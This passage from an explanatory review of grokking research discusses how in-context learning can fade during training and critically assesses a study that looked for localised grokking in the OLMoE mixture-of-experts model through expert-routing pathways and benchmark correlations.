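Aaditya Singh and colleagues found that a transformer's ability to learn from examples in its input can fade with long training, as the model comes to rely on information stored in its weights, but that the ability stays strong with weight decay. In another application of their theory to language models, Varma and colleagues suggest that learning from the input is the more efficient circuit when the dataset is large, so weight decay preserves it. The explanation is plausible, but they offered it after the result and didn't measure either circuit's efficiency.

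### A language model with seven billion weights

Large language models usually see most of their training text only about once, so they have little opportunity to memorise an example first and learn the general rule later. This makes ordinary grokking difficult to define for them. In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues reported no clear signs of grokking in such models. They thought the best representation of language might be too messy, or that pretraining might remove the need to learn representations from scratch for each task.

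Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights. Each layer of such a model contains many separate modules, called experts, and a router sends each piece of text through only a few of them. They examined ten saved copies of the model, evenly spaced through pretraining, and reported that grokking occurs locally, with different groups of training texts and test questions going through it at different times.

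They had to redefine both memorisation and generalisation. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss became low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they gave each copy light extra training in following instructions, then scored it on benchmarks in mathematics, programming, common sense and a scientific subject. Benchmark scores typically began to rise steadily only after many texts had been memorised. Mathematics and programming required more memorised texts than the other two before scores rose.

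This delay is only loosely comparable with the original one. When a model makes a single pass through its data, its loss on a text can become low before it has trained on that text. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that earlier work might have counted it as generalisation. Loss also measures how well the model predicts the next word, while a benchmark requires a correct solution. A gap between the two could mean only that solving a mathematics problem is harder than predicting text about mathematics. On arithmetic tables, by contrast, training and test questions are equally hard.

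The way the team grouped the data also exaggerates the jumps. They sorted benchmark questions by the step after which the model always answered them correctly, and excluded questions that never reached this point. Accuracy within each group therefore has to rise sharply at that step, however gradually the model learned overall. The team then paired each group with the most similar group of training texts, so the length of each delay depends partly on the sorting and matching.

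For each text, the team recorded the main experts the router chose in each layer and called this list a pathway. The distance between two pathways is the number of changes needed to turn one into the other, so 3-1-5 and 3-4-5 are one step apart. After the loss on a set of texts had levelled off, the average distance between their pathways kept falling. The fall was steepest in the early layers, while in the last layer the distance rose. Similar texts apparently came to use more of the same experts, a change the training loss did not reflect.

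Across the four subjects, the correlation between this distance and benchmark accuracy ranged from −0.93 to −0.98, while the correlation for validation loss ranged from −0.58 to 0.55. These figures are less impressive than they look because they come from at most ten saved copies of one model. The team used only copies saved after accuracy had begun its steady rise, and anything else that changed steadily during that period would also correlate strongly with accuracy. A second measure, of how smoothly a text's pathway runs from one layer to the next, has an unresolved inconsistency in its sign. Under the paper's formula, a lower value means a smoother pathway, yet the team reports that the value rises with accuracy and interprets this as smoother routing.

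Of the grokking theories, gradual hidden progress fits these results best, since the model's internal organisation changes while its loss on those texts is flat. The theory did not predict the results, and testing it would require forecasting a model's benchmark scores from its pathways before seeing the scores. Late feature learning is also consistent with a change in routing, but the team's theoretical bound assumes the lazy regime, in which features hardly change. Varma and colleagues' caution about many circuits fits the scattered timing, although they did not estimate how long any delay should last. The study is not evidence against the weight-norm or circuit-efficiency theories, because it varied neither the weight norm nor weight decay and did not compare the efficiency of memorising and generalising circuits.
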